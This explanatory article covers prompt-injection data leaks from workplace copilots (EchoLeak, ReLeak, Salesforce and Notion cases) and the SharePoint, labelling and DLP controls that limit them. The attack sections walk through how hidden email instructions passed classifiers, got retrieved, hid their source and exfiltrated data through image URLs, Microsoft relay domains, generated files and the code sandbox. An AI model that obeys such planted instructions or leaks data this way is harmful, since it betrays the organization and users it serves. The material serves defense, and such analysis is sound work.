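# Enterprise controls and deployment decisions for AI copilots after zero-click data leaks

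## How a workplace copilot can leak data from an email nobody opened

A copilot is an AI assistant built into workplace software that answers questions using the user's own mail, files, chats and calendar. The best-documented example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, or Copilot, which runs inside Word, Excel, Outlook, PowerPoint and Teams. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). Salesforce and Notion sell similar assistants.

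In June 2025 the startup Aim Security disclosed that one email could make Copilot send an organization's private data to an outsider. The recipient did not need to open the email, click on anything or approve a request. Researchers call this a zero-click attack because the victim only has to use the assistant as usual. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, which Aim named EchoLeak. In December 2026 the same team, by then part of the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more zero-click attacks on Copilot under the name ReLeak. Microsoft had fixed those too, and nobody has reported a theft using any of the four attacks. But all four relied on a weakness that the fixes did not remove, which is that language models cannot reliably tell instructions they should follow from text they should only read.

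### How a copilot answers a question

Suppose an employee asks Copilot when a supplier's contract runs out. The language model has no information about the company's contracts, so Copilot first searches for relevant material and adds it to the question for the model to base its answer on. This step is called grounding. According to Microsoft's documentation, the search runs through Microsoft Graph, which gives Microsoft 365 programs access to an organization's emails, chats and documents. Copilot then sends the expanded prompt to the model and returns the response to the app where the employee typed the question. The general technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

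Copilot searches only within the organization's tenant, its separate environment in Microsoft's cloud, and retrieves only files that the person asking is allowed to open. This limit prevents employees from using Copilot to read colleagues' restricted files. It does much less against an attacker whose instructions reach the model during an employee's session, because the search then runs with that employee's access rights, and a finance director, for example, has access to a great deal of data.

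Copilot searches by meaning as well as by matching words. Microsoft describes a semantic index that converts text into vectors, long lists of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A user searching for an email in which a colleague praised a vendor will also find messages containing "elated" or "amazed". A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as the texts become less related.

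The index includes the user's own mailbox. Microsoft turns the index on automatically, and administrators cannot disable it as a whole. The copilot can therefore retrieve a stranger's email alongside a memo from the legal department, even if nobody has read the email. The usual advice to leave suspicious messages unopened gives no protection here.

In the last stage, the chat window displays Copilot's answer, which is written in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and pictures. When an answer contains a picture, the user's browser fetches it from whatever web address the answer gives, without the user clicking anything. That address can also carry data, because anything appended to it reaches the server, and whoever runs the server can read it in the log.

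### Instructions and data in one stream

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an assistant will read, so that the assistant follows them as if the user had given them. Reddy and Gujral cite a 2023 demonstration in which hidden text on a web page caused a chatbot to override its own rules. The attacker doesn't have to use the assistant directly, so an outsider without a login can target a company's copilot by emailing the company.

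The weakness arises because a model receives the vendor's standing instructions, the employee's question and the retrieved documents as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that it processes. The programmer Simon Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved that problem by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no second channel for data. Willison writes in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that models cannot consider the source of tokens by the time they process them.

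Vendors can mark retrieved text as coming from outside and train the model to disregard any commands within the marks, as Reddy and Gujral recommend. However, the marks are more tokens in the same sequence, and training makes the model less likely to follow an outsider's commands but does not rule it out. Vendors also cannot screen out everything that looks like an instruction, because business email is full of requests to send a summary, collect the figures or leave a matter out of the minutes. Such requests are harmless when a person reads them.

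Models have become much harder to fool. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, discusses a July 2026 test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. Across 72 scenarios of indirect prompt injection against coding agents, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in their automatic mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and described a malicious software package that he did not see how any version of that mode could stop. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4 per cent, which could be enough for an attacker because email costs almost nothing to send. The test also covered coding agents rather than workplace copilots. That same summer, Cato's researchers got their instructions past the defences of Copilot, which employees already use, and Britain's National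 Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

If an organization cannot count on the model to refuse, it has to look at what surrounds the model. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together allow an attacker to steal data:

- The system has access to private data.
- The system takes in untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker could control.
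- The system has some way of communicating with the outside, an exit through which data can leave.

A workplace copilot meets the first condition, access to private data, by design, since customers pay for it to answer from company data. The inbox meets the second by exposing it to untrusted content. Exits are the least visible of the three because many look like conveniences, such as a picture in an answer, a clickable link, a web search, or a program that the assistant writes and runs. If any one condition is absent, the theft fails even if the model would follow the attacker's instructions: there is no private data to take, the instructions never reach the model, or the data stays in the employee's chat window. Willison considers the exit the easiest of the three to remove without making the assistant much less useful.

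The same combination has produced leaks outside Microsoft. In September 2025 researchers at Noma Security put instructions into a Salesforce web form that collects sales enquiries. When a Salesforce user later asked the company's AI agent about the enquiry, the agent placed customers' email addresses in an image URL. Salesforce allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired and the researchers had registered it. That month another researcher hid instructions in a PDF as white text on a white background, which made Notion's agent send out a client list through its web search tool. Unlike EchoLeak, the Notion attack was not zero-click, because a user had to request a summary of the PDF.

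### EchoLeak

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot before they had a complete attack, Aim co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman (2025) in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*. They had to get past several separate defences, which *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, describes in order.

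The first was a classifier that Microsoft had trained to recognize injected instructions and block them before they reached the model. The researchers worded their email as though it addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, assistants or Copilot, and the classifier let it through. Ravia attributes this partly to a shortage of good examples of real attacks to train on, and partly to the endless variety of topics, tones and languages an attacker can use to phrase the same instructions.

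Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. A message about one subject comes up only when someone asks about it. The researchers therefore wrote a long email, which a retrieval system would cut into pieces, and presented each piece as guidance on a different everyday matter, such as staff onboarding or leave of absence. An employee's question about any of these could bring a piece into the model's input. The researchers had also considered using altered copies of the same text. With an OpenAI embedding model, which turns text into vectors, they found that randomly swapping and adding characters could lower the cosine similarity between a text and its altered copy to 0.7, though a language model would presumably still understand both. Copies spread out this way might come up for almost any question. Since Microsoft does not publish the details of its retrieval engine, the team used the long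 email instead, which worked.

Once the instructions were in the model's input, they directed it to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address on the attacker's server. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", because text from an untrusted outsider makes the model draw on trusted internal data. He argues that this narrower term will help engineers design more specific defences, much as the concept of a stack overflow did. Willison saw no new pattern and no need for a name. The disagreement has little effect on the remedy, since under either description the problem begins when outside text and internal data share an input.

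The attack still needed a way to send the data out. Copilot removed links to external sites from its answers, but its filter recognized only the usual Markdown notation for links and missed a less common one. This gave the researchers an attack that worked if the user clicked the link. Markdown images have the same two notations, and the filter missed the less common one there too, so the researchers replaced the link with an image that the browser would load automatically.

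The last barrier was Microsoft's list of approved domains from which the browser could load images on Copilot's page. The attacker's server was not on the list, but Microsoft's own SharePoint and Teams services were. A SharePoint function would forward a request to an outside server if the victim had first accepted an invitation to the attacker's site, and a Teams function would do so without an invitation. When the browser requested an image through Teams, Teams forwarded the request to the attacker's server, with the secret included in the address. Another line in the email, worded as a compliance rule, kept Copilot from listing the message among its sources. An employee would have seen at most a broken image in the answer.

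The attack could take anything in the model's input at that moment: the earlier conversation, whatever Copilot had fetched for the question, and preloaded details such as the names of the user and the organization. This is less than everything the employee could open, and it varies with what people ask and how widely Copilot searches on their behalf.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found more problems in May and finished the fix that month on its own servers. The flaw was made public on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of software flaws. Gruss told Goldman that the delay was on the very high side, partly because the problem was new. Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

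Most of what Microsoft had to fix was ordinary software: a filter that missed a notation, and a trusted service that would relay requests to anyone. Engineers know how to fix such flaws permanently. The classifier's failure is different, because the next attacker can write a different email. Willison had noticed that vendors almost always respond to these reports by blocking the route the data took out. This stops the reported theft, but only works until someone finds another route.

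### ReLeak

Over the following year, Copilot gained new abilities, including creating files and running code. Other researchers kept finding ways to extract data from Microsoft's assistants. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes an attack that needs a single click on a link. *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw* (Knight, 2026) reports the ChatMate attack, which uses a malicious Word document. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covers CoSnitch, which combines a link with planted memories. On 3 December 2026, the team behind EchoLeak, by then renamed Cato AI Labs, published *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), which sets out three attack chains that need no click.

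All three chains begin as EchoLeak did. An email with hidden instructions arrives, and Copilot retrieves it, still unread, when the employee asks a routine work question. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Microsoft's classifiers again failed to stop instructions phrased as legitimate requests. The chains differ in how the data gets out.

| Exit | How the data left | Identifier | Date of Microsoft's fix |
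|---|---|---|---|
| Image address | The browser loaded an image from Copilot's answer, and Bing's servers passed the request to the attacker | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November 2026 |
| Generated file | Microsoft's background processing followed a link inside a document that Copilot had created | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November 2026 |
| Code | A program in Copilot's code interpreter contacted the attacker's server directly | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September 2026 |

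The image chain closely resembles EchoLeak, with Bing in place of Teams. Microsoft had closed one relay among its approved services, but another was still available.

The file chain uses Copilot's ability to create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF documents and save them to OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's file stores. The researchers had Copilot write a document containing a link with confidential data in the address. Microsoft's servers followed the link while routinely processing the new file. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Cato's findings, says that in the tests the data left between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. An employee who noticed something odd and closed the chat would not have stopped the leak.

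Copilot's code interpreter runs Python programs in a sandbox, an environment that should be sealed off from everything else. Microsoft's documentation states that no network traffic enters or leaves the sandbox, but the researchers used the code chain to send a request out. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 out of 10 on revision. Agents that customers build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same interpreter, but nobody has confirmed that the flaw affected them.

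In the file and code chains, the data left from Microsoft's cloud without passing through the employee's browser, so a company that inspected every connection from its own laptops and offices would not have seen it. In EchoLeak and the image chain, the browser contacted only Microsoft's own domains, which a Microsoft 365 customer can hardly block. Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published, which is somewhat reassuring, but customers would have had few ways to notice an attack.

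Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) gives the date of each fix. Depending on when Cato reported each flaw, the code chain stayed open for another four to seven weeks, and the image and file chains for roughly twelve to sixteen. Microsoft made all the repairs on its servers, so customers had nothing to install. They also could not speed up the work, and while it was under way they did not know there was anything to guard against.

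More such attack chains are likely. Antipov reports that Cato's researchers used AI agents in their search. Under human direction, the agents devised test cases, analysed Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt. Attackers can do the same, and work that took Aim three months in 2024 and 2025 will probably take less time. Faisal quotes Cato as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial reason to say this, but four working attacks on one product in under two years support the claim.

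It is unclear whether customers could have protected themselves, because the discoverers of EchoLeak gave two answers. Ravia wrote that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers from the same team, attributed the risk to Copilot's default configuration and added that organizations could apply data-loss-prevention tags or configure Copilot to ignore external email. The answers may differ because the settings arrived with the fix. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft's patches introduced options for keeping outside communications away from Copilot in some contexts. The second answer is sound in principle, since Copilot cannot follow instructions in an email it never retrieves.

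A customer can't control how the model treats the text it receives or how soon Microsoft repairs a flaw, but it has some control over which files the copilot can search, whose messages go into the prompt, which routes data can take out of the organization, and whether to use the product at all. Each restriction removes something employees find useful, and the organization has to choose among them before it knows what the next attack will look like. What should the customer change if the vendor patches every reported attack but the underlying weakness remains?

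## Narrowing what the copilot can retrieve

A customer can start by narrowing the copilot's retrieval scope, the set of items it can find and use for a given employee. By default, Copilot can retrieve everything the employee has permission to open, which is often much more than the employee needs. This excess access is called oversharing, and Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* ranks it as the largest data security risk in a Copilot deployment. Microsoft designed its controls mainly to stop employees from coming across confidential files by accident, but the same controls limit what an attacker could take through a hijacked copilot.

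### How files become open to too many people

Oversharing usually results from a setting that nobody thought much about. A SharePoint site owner who doesn't want to list colleagues one by one can add the built-in group "Everyone except external users", which lets every employee open what the team saves there. A default sharing link that works for everyone in the company can have the same effect. *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents* (Minasyan, 2025) lists both among the common causes, along with broken inheritance, which is harder to spot. A file normally takes its permissions from its folder, and the folder from the site. Once someone gives a folder its own permissions, later changes to the site's permissions no longer reach it, so an administrator can tighten the site and leave a payroll folder as open as before.

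Abandoned sites add to the problem because they stay online with the same members and links after a project ends and its manager leaves the company, and nobody remains to notice a mistake. Active sites often lack good records too. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Investigating Privacy Compromise on SharePoint Sites*, Gregory Touhill of Carnegie Mellon University says that many data owners don't document who has access to their files and why. The article covers an exposure of personal and health information that the US Air Force, in an email to its members, linked to SharePoint permissions.

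Staff at the University of Agder in Norway had kept documents with personal data in open Teams folders since the university adopted Teams in August 2018, but an employee noticed only in February 2024. About 16,000 people were affected, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* (2024). The documents included national identity numbers, special exam arrangements and a list of refugees from Ukraine. Norway's data protection authority fined the university about €12,700. Copilot was not involved, and any employee could have found the files with an ordinary search.

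A copilot makes such a mistake more serious. In June 2024 the Norwegian newspaper Khrono reported that job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments had been open to every employee of the University of Oslo. The university told the authority that staff would have had to look for the files or come across them by chance, which made harm less likely. *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), the authority's report on a Copilot project with the Norwegian university NTNU, says this argument normally has some merit. It is weaker in an organization that uses Copilot, because Copilot easily finds information in obscure places that employees may not have known they could open.

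During the Australian government's 2024 trial of Copilot, some participants found sensitive documents that they should not have been able to open, according to *Whole-of-government adoption of generative AI*, an evaluation by the country's Digital Transformation Agency. The agencies had not properly checked how they stored their data beforehand. One agency's representative called it a problem of governance and data management rather than of Copilot. That is a fair description of the cause, but the documents had attracted little attention until Copilot arrived.

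### Permission and discovery

Permission determines whether an employee may open a file, while discovery determines whether the copilot will find it when the employee asks a question. People often confuse the two because, before copilots, a file that was hard to find was partly protected even if its permissions were too broad. For example, everyone could open a salary list in a forgotten folder, but hardly anyone knew it existed.

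An organization can therefore deal with an overshared file by correcting its permissions or by hiding it from the copilot. Hiding is quick and easy to reverse, but an employee who has the file's address can still open it. Correcting the permissions removes the unwanted access, but somebody has to know who should have access. Microsoft offers two controls that affect whether a file can be found and two that affect who can open it.

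| Control | Who can still open the file | When Copilot can still find the file |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted SharePoint Search | Everyone who could before | If the site is on an approved list, or the employee owns the file or has used it recently |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Everyone who could before | Not through a general search, but Copilot can work on the file while the employee has it open |
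| Restricted Access Control | Only people who had permission and belong to a named group | When someone in that group asks |
| Site access review | Everyone who could before, until the site's owner removes them | When anyone who still has permission asks |

### Microsoft's four controls

Restricted SharePoint Search was Microsoft's first response to the problem. An administrator lists up to 100 sites whose permissions somebody has checked, and Copilot and company-wide search can then search only those sites, with some exceptions. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes a marketing specialist whose company has a budgeting site with careless permissions. When he asks Copilot about budgets, it answers from that site. After the administrator turns on the setting and leaves the budgeting site off the list, Copilot no longer shows him anything from it. The setting takes effect within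 an hour.

The exceptions are large. Copilot can still use the employee's own email, chats and calendar, and the files in OneDrive, their personal file store. It can also use files from sites the employee often visits, files colleagues have shared directly, and files the employee has viewed, edited or created, up to the last 2,000 in all. For someone who handles ten files a day, that is about nine months' work. The list is limited to 100 sites, but a hub site and the sites attached to it count as one entry, so an administrator who approves a hub without checking its attached sites may let an overshared site back in. The list also makes search worse for every employee, including those without Copilot. Office 365 IT Pros' *How SharePoint Online Restricted Content Discovery Works* calls it "a horrible but expedient solution".

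Microsoft is withdrawing Restricted SharePoint Search. Organizations have not been able to turn it on since 31 July 2026, and it will stop working on 31 January 2027, with no extensions, according to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026). Microsoft won't transfer customers' settings to the replacement, and warns that restricted content may become discoverable again if they do nothing. With the replacement, Copilot can search a new site until somebody blocks it, instead of ignoring the site until somebody adds it to an approved list. An organization that relied on the list therefore has to review the sites it left off and keep watching for new ones.

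The change may also cost some customers money. Berry (2026), in *Restricted SharePoint Search Retiring Jan. 2027*, notes that the old control came with SharePoint Online, while the new one is part of SharePoint Advanced Management, which requires either at least one Copilot licence or a separate plan for every SharePoint user. Companies that already pay for Copilot should qualify, so the cost would fall mainly on those that used the list to tidy up before buying Copilot.

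*Restricted Content Discovery*, the replacement, blocks individual sites. When an administrator turns it on for a site, SharePoint flags every file there in the search index so that Copilot skips it when looking for material. The files remain in the index, so searches for legal cases and automatic labelling still work. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* says that updating the index may take over a week for a site with more than 500,000 items, during which Copilot could still find some of the files the organization wants to hide.

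The block doesn't change who can open the files, and searches within the site still work. An employee who opens a document from a blocked site in Word can still ask Copilot to summarize it. The block also can't cover OneDrive, where employees keep drafts and copies of the same documents. Microsoft warns against blocking too many sites, because Copilot gives less accurate and complete answers when it has less material to draw on.

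Until mid-2026, Copilot could still find a file on a blocked site for an employee who had recently viewed, edited or shared it. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was removing this exception for existing blocks as well as new ones. It planned to start and finish in late July, then moved the end date to late September. Copilot's buttons and menus also disappear from blocked sites. Office 365 IT Pros' *Restricted Content Discovery Gets a Makeover* (2026) calls the old exception a corner case and predicts no dramatic effect from the change. That is right for accidental discovery, since employees who shouldn't see a file have rarely opened it recently. Removing the exception matters more against an attacker, who may have hijacked the copilot of someone who works with the files every day.

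*Restricted Access Control* limits a site to members of up to ten groups named by an administrator. To open anything there, an employee needs both the original permission and membership in one of those groups. Someone outside the groups can't get in with an old sharing link, and Copilot can't use the site's contents for them either. This is the strongest of the four controls, and the one most likely to produce complaints from people who turn out to need the site.

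In its instructions, Microsoft describes some gaps in the lock. People with direct permission to a file may still see it in search results, and its name can reveal a good deal even if they can't open it. Private and shared channels in Teams keep their files on separate sites, so each needs its own lock, and outside participants in a shared channel are exempt. Employees can still share files with people outside the named groups unless an administrator changes a second setting. Those people can't open the files while the lock is on, but the invitations may create permissions that take effect once it is removed.

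In a *site access review*, administrators ask a site's owner to check who has access, since the owner is most likely to know who should. For compliance reasons, administrators can't see the details of individual files, so they email the owner a link to a list of the site's most widely shared items. They can customize the email, partly so that owners don't mistake it for a suspicious message. The owner can remove people, groups and links before marking the review as complete. Nothing about the site changes until the owner responds. Microsoft's *Initiate site access reviews for Data access governance reports* gives a limit of 100 sites per batch from the web page. Administrators can request more with a script, but reviews based on the general permissions report may not exceed 1,000 a month. The reviews don't cover OneDrive.

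### A clean-up project, step by step

An organization that wants to clean up before it gives employees a copilot can use these controls in sequence.

1. **Scan.** Administrators run reports to find the sites that are open to the most people. Microsoft recommends a full snapshot of permissions every quarter and a monthly report on what employees have shared in the past 28 days. A report that lists every site a given group can reach was rolling out in November 2026, according to Microsoft's *Permission report for a given group* (2026).
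2. **Contain.** They block the riskiest sites from Copilot with Restricted Content Discovery. If employees shouldn't be able to open the files at all in the meantime, they use Restricted Access Control.
3. **Ask the owners.** They send out access reviews, after finding a new owner for any site that has lost its old one.
4. **Fix the permissions.** Owners remove the "everyone" groups, replace company-wide links and correct folders that no longer follow the site's settings. Administrators archive the sites that nobody uses.
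5. **Lift the block.** Copilot can then use the files again, but only for the employees who should have them. SharePoint has to update the index again first, so the files don't return at once.

Minasyan describes a scan in Purview, Microsoft's data protection suite, that by default runs automatically each week and covers the 100 most active sites. Abandoned sites will almost never be among them, so administrators have to look for those separately.

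It also makes sense to block some sites before scanning anything, since companies already know that files such as salary records are confidential, and an unnecessary block does little harm. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* advises administrators to start by blocking areas they already know are sensitive, such as personnel, finance, legal and merger files. It then recommends fixing ownership and "everyone" groups before unusual cases, because those two usually cause more of the exposure.

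The permissions still need to be corrected after the second step, even though Copilot no longer finds the files, because other vendors' assistants may rely on them too. Microsoft notes in a comparison that ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise, when they work from a synchronized copy of SharePoint, apply the permissions as they stood at the last synchronization. An employee who has lost access to a file might therefore still get answers from it until the next synchronization.

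The cleanup also has to be repeated, because employees keep creating sites and links and joining new groups. If an organization cleans up only once, before rolling out the copilot, overly broad access will gradually return.

Techzine reports that Microsoft's plan for dealing with oversharing allows two to four days for a pilot and two to four weeks for deployment, followed by continuing maintenance. The limit of 1,000 reviews a month suggests that large organizations will need longer. The Air Force had more than 6,000 SharePoint sites and libraries in 2022, so sending the review requests alone would take six months. A sensible project would review only the sites with the worst exposure, but reviewing even a tenth of them would require owners to make 600 decisions on top of their other work.

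Reports from organizations support this. Gartner's *The State of Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2024), based on the company's own survey, found that security work took more effort than customers had expected. NTNU, which has about 9,000 employees, decided in 2024 that it was not ready to give Copilot to all of them, partly because its information was not well enough organized. Neither source measures how long a full clean-up takes, so an organization planning one would do better to time the work on a few dozen of its own sites than to trust the vendor's estimate.

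Independent figures on how common oversharing is are scarce too. Norway's data protection authority says in *Copilot med personvernbriller på* that it very often sees personal data stored where the wrong people can open it, but it gives no percentage. *Two-thirds of firms delay Copilot over SharePoint risks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a CoreView survey of 279 decision-makers, in which 66 per cent said that they had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it would expose confidential SharePoint data. CoreView sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, and its survey measured fear of exposure rather than actual oversharing. The regulator has no commercial interest, but it mostly hears from organizations where something has already gone wrong. Together, the two sources make it reasonable for an organization to assume that it has the problem until a scan shows otherwise.

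### Google Workspace and Slack

Since April 2026, Google has let administrators choose which of Gmail, Chat, Calendar and Drive its assistant, Gemini, may search (*Introducing Workspace Intelligence, with admin controls*, 2026). If an administrator turns off Gmail, Gemini stops searching the employee's mail, although the employee can still add a source to a question by hand. This is much cruder than blocking a single site, because it excludes harmless messages along with confidential ones. But it covers email, which none of Microsoft's four SharePoint controls does.

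Gemini can use the document that an employee has open even when Drive is turned off as a source, according to Google's *Control Workspace Intelligence for generative AI features*. A separate setting removes Gemini's features from one service but doesn't protect the data in it. In Google's example, an employee who can't use Gemini in Drive can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a spreadsheet stored in Drive. To protect the data, an administrator has to turn off the source as well as the feature. Administrators can also cut Gemini off from all of an employee's Workspace data, which leaves a general chatbot without information about the company.

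Slack has finer controls. Slack's *Restrict AI access to certain channels, canvases, and lists* describes a switch that stops its AI from using a particular channel, shared document or list, and administrators can exclude many channels at once with a script. According to Slack's *Privacy Principles*, they can also keep all files out of AI search answers, or only those stored in outside services such as Google Drive and SharePoint. Without such restrictions, Slack's AI search, like Copilot, draws on whatever the employee can read, including direct messages.

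### What a hijacked copilot can still reach

Vendors often present a permissions clean-up as protection against attackers as well as curious colleagues. Microsoft's guide to oversharing warns that someone who takes over one account gains "AI-assisted reconnaissance across every document that account can reach". By the same reasoning, reducing the number of files an employee can open limits what an attacker can steal through indirect prompt injection.

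This argument is correct, but exposure is the likelihood of a successful leak multiplied by the value of the data it could reach, and cleaning up SharePoint reduces only the value. The attacker's email still arrives in the mailbox, Copilot can still retrieve it, and data can still leave by the same routes. The likelihood might even rise slightly, because a search engine passes on only the best matches, and a malicious email could come up more often when it competes with fewer documents. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the effect is probably small compared with the benefit of removing thousands of confidential files.

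How much a permissions clean-up helps depends on whose copilot the attacker hijacks. Suppose a company has 50,000 files open to everyone by mistake. For a marketing assistant who needs 2,000 other files, the clean-up cuts the number within reach from 52,000 to 2,000, or by 96 per cent. For a finance director who needs 50,000 other files, it cuts the number from 100,000 to 50,000, or by half, and the remaining files include the accounts and the merger plans. The amount an attacker can steal may not fall by the same percentage, because attacks such as EchoLeak can take only what Copilot has put into the model's input at that moment. But a clean-up helps much less against an attacker who picks the finance director, whose address is usually easy to guess, than against one who emails the whole company and takes whatever comes back.

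Correcting permissions removes access that an employee should never have had, but it can't go further without preventing the employee from working. It therefore can't stop the copilot from reaching anything the employee has legitimate access to.

On SharePoint, Restricted Content Discovery can limit Copilot further. It hides a site from Copilot even for people who have permission to use the site, and since Microsoft's change in mid-2026 this includes files they worked on recently. A company could hide its merger site from the finance director's Copilot while the director keeps access to the site. The director could then no longer ask Copilot to find or compare those files. That loss is probably worth accepting permanently for a small number of very sensitive sites, although Microsoft presents the block mainly as a way to gain time while permissions are corrected.

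But confidential information doesn't stay on one site. The finance director receives the merger documents as email attachments, saves a draft to OneDrive and discusses the price in a Teams chat, and the block covers none of these. Norway's data protection authority noted in November 2024 that customers couldn't turn off Copilot's access to employees' mailboxes, presumably because Microsoft considered it a central feature. Microsoft has since added an option to exclude email from outside the organization, but Copilot still uses internal email when that option is on.

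A chief executive's mailbox may hold board papers, legal advice and complaints about senior staff. The chief executive is supposed to have access to all of it, so the copilot can still retrieve it even after the organization removes every excess permission. To block retrieval of a particular message or attachment, the organization needs a rule that applies to the item itself, such as one based on a sensitivity label.

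## Sensitivity labels and data-loss-prevention rules

A sensitivity label is a marking such as "Confidential" that stays with a file or email wherever it goes. A label can add a header to the page and show its name in Word or Outlook, but Copilot can read a labelled file as easily as any other unless the label also encrypts it. To keep the content out of Copilot's answers, the organization needs a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule, which blocks a specified use of content that meets a condition.

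Companies have mostly used DLP rules to stop employees from sending confidential files to outsiders. Office 365 IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) notes that using one to keep Copilot from using files inside the company was new. Microsoft was previewing the rule by March 2025 and released it fully that June. The rule applies to individual items, including the emails and OneDrive drafts that a site block misses.

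### How an item gets its label

Employees can choose a label from a menu while they write, but this works only if they know the right label and remember to apply it. Microsoft's *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels* therefore advises organizations to label content before Copilot accesses it, by setting a default label or using software that assigns one.

An administrator can, for example, set a default label for a SharePoint library. ESPC's *Stickers, peeled, then auto-applied* describes a trial in which existing files in libraries of a few thousand items received the label within an hour. A single default suits a library that holds only payroll files, but it will be wrong for many of the files in a library that mixes payroll with lunch menus.

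An automatic labelling policy can search old files across many sites for unlabelled Office documents and label those that match a description. The hard part is identifying the right files, according to *Use Auto-Label Policies to Protect Old Files from Copilot*. The policy can replace a lower-priority label, but never one that an employee applied by hand, so a contract that an employee mistakenly marked "Public" stays outside the DLP rule. These policies also handle only Office files and PDFs so, as Office 365 IT Pros points out, they don't cover the video files of Teams meetings.

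Copilot labels some of what it writes. Microsoft says that if an employee asks for a proposal based on one file marked "Highly Confidential" and another marked "Confidential", the proposal gets the higher label. This works in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. Without this labelling, every summary of a confidential file would become an unlabelled copy. Employees can still make unlabelled copies by pasting a paragraph into a Teams chat, since Copilot doesn't recognize the labels that protect Teams chats.

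### What the rule does

An administrator creates the rule in Purview, applies it to Copilot, picks one or more labels, and chooses the action that prevents Copilot from processing content with those labels. (The same menu offers separate rules for external email and web searches.) In Microsoft's example, a company with five labels blocks "Highly Confidential" and "Personal" and lets Copilot use anything marked "Confidential", "Internal" or "Public".

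When an employee asks a question, Copilot searches as usual. If it finds an item with a blocked label, it leaves the content out of the answer, though it may still cite the item. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* explains that the rule removes Copilot's right to extract the text. The title and other metadata remain searchable because labels have never protected them. A file called "downsizing plan" reveals its most sensitive information before anyone opens it, so employees should give confidential documents titles that don't disclose their contents.

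Office 365 IT Pros tested the preview with three documents about an invented cryptocurrency regulation in Iceland. Copilot found all three. After two of them received a blocked label, it found only the third and did not indicate that the others existed. In February 2026, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot about a labelled email on a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it had found an internal message but could not disclose the content, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Both results are consistent with Microsoft's description, which says only that a blocked item could appear among the citations. An organization that must keep even a document's existence secret also needs to hide the site that stores it.

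Inside Word, Excel and PowerPoint, Copilot checks the labels on the open file and any other file mentioned in the prompt. Birch (2025), in *Announcing Public Preview of DLP for M365 Copilot*, says that a blocked label on the open file stops Copilot from summarizing it, writing in it or chatting about it. But when Office 365 IT Pros tested the preview for *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025), a Word document kept its automatic summary after it received a blocked label. Copilot also answered a suggested question about the document, then refused the same question when the tester typed it.

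### Encryption and the right to copy

A label can also encrypt an item and set each reader's usage rights. The VIEW right lets a person open the item, and the EXTRACT right lets them copy text from it. Copilot can summarize the item only if the employee has both rights. If the employee has VIEW but not EXTRACT, Microsoft says, Copilot can link to the file but not summarize it, and the employee can't use Copilot in the app while the file is open.

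Encryption restricts Copilot only for readers who aren't allowed to copy the text. A DLP rule can block Copilot for everyone on a merger team, for example, while still letting them copy and paste. At many organizations that encrypt their files, Copilot can still read them because the default permission level for an encrypting label, Editor, includes EXTRACT, the right to copy text. In Outlook, "Do Not Forward" withholds this right, but "Encrypt-Only" grants it.

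The person who encrypts an item always keeps the right to extract from it. If a finance director encrypts a board paper, a colleague without the EXTRACT right can't get a summary from Copilot, but the director can. An attacker who hijacked the director's copilot could get one too. In the Edge browser, Copilot can use encrypted text from the active tab even if the user lacks the EXTRACT right, unless the organization has set up DLP in Edge.

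With Double Key Encryption, the customer holds one of the two keys, so Microsoft can't decrypt the item alone and Copilot can't use it at all. Microsoft intends this encryption for an organization's most sensitive data.

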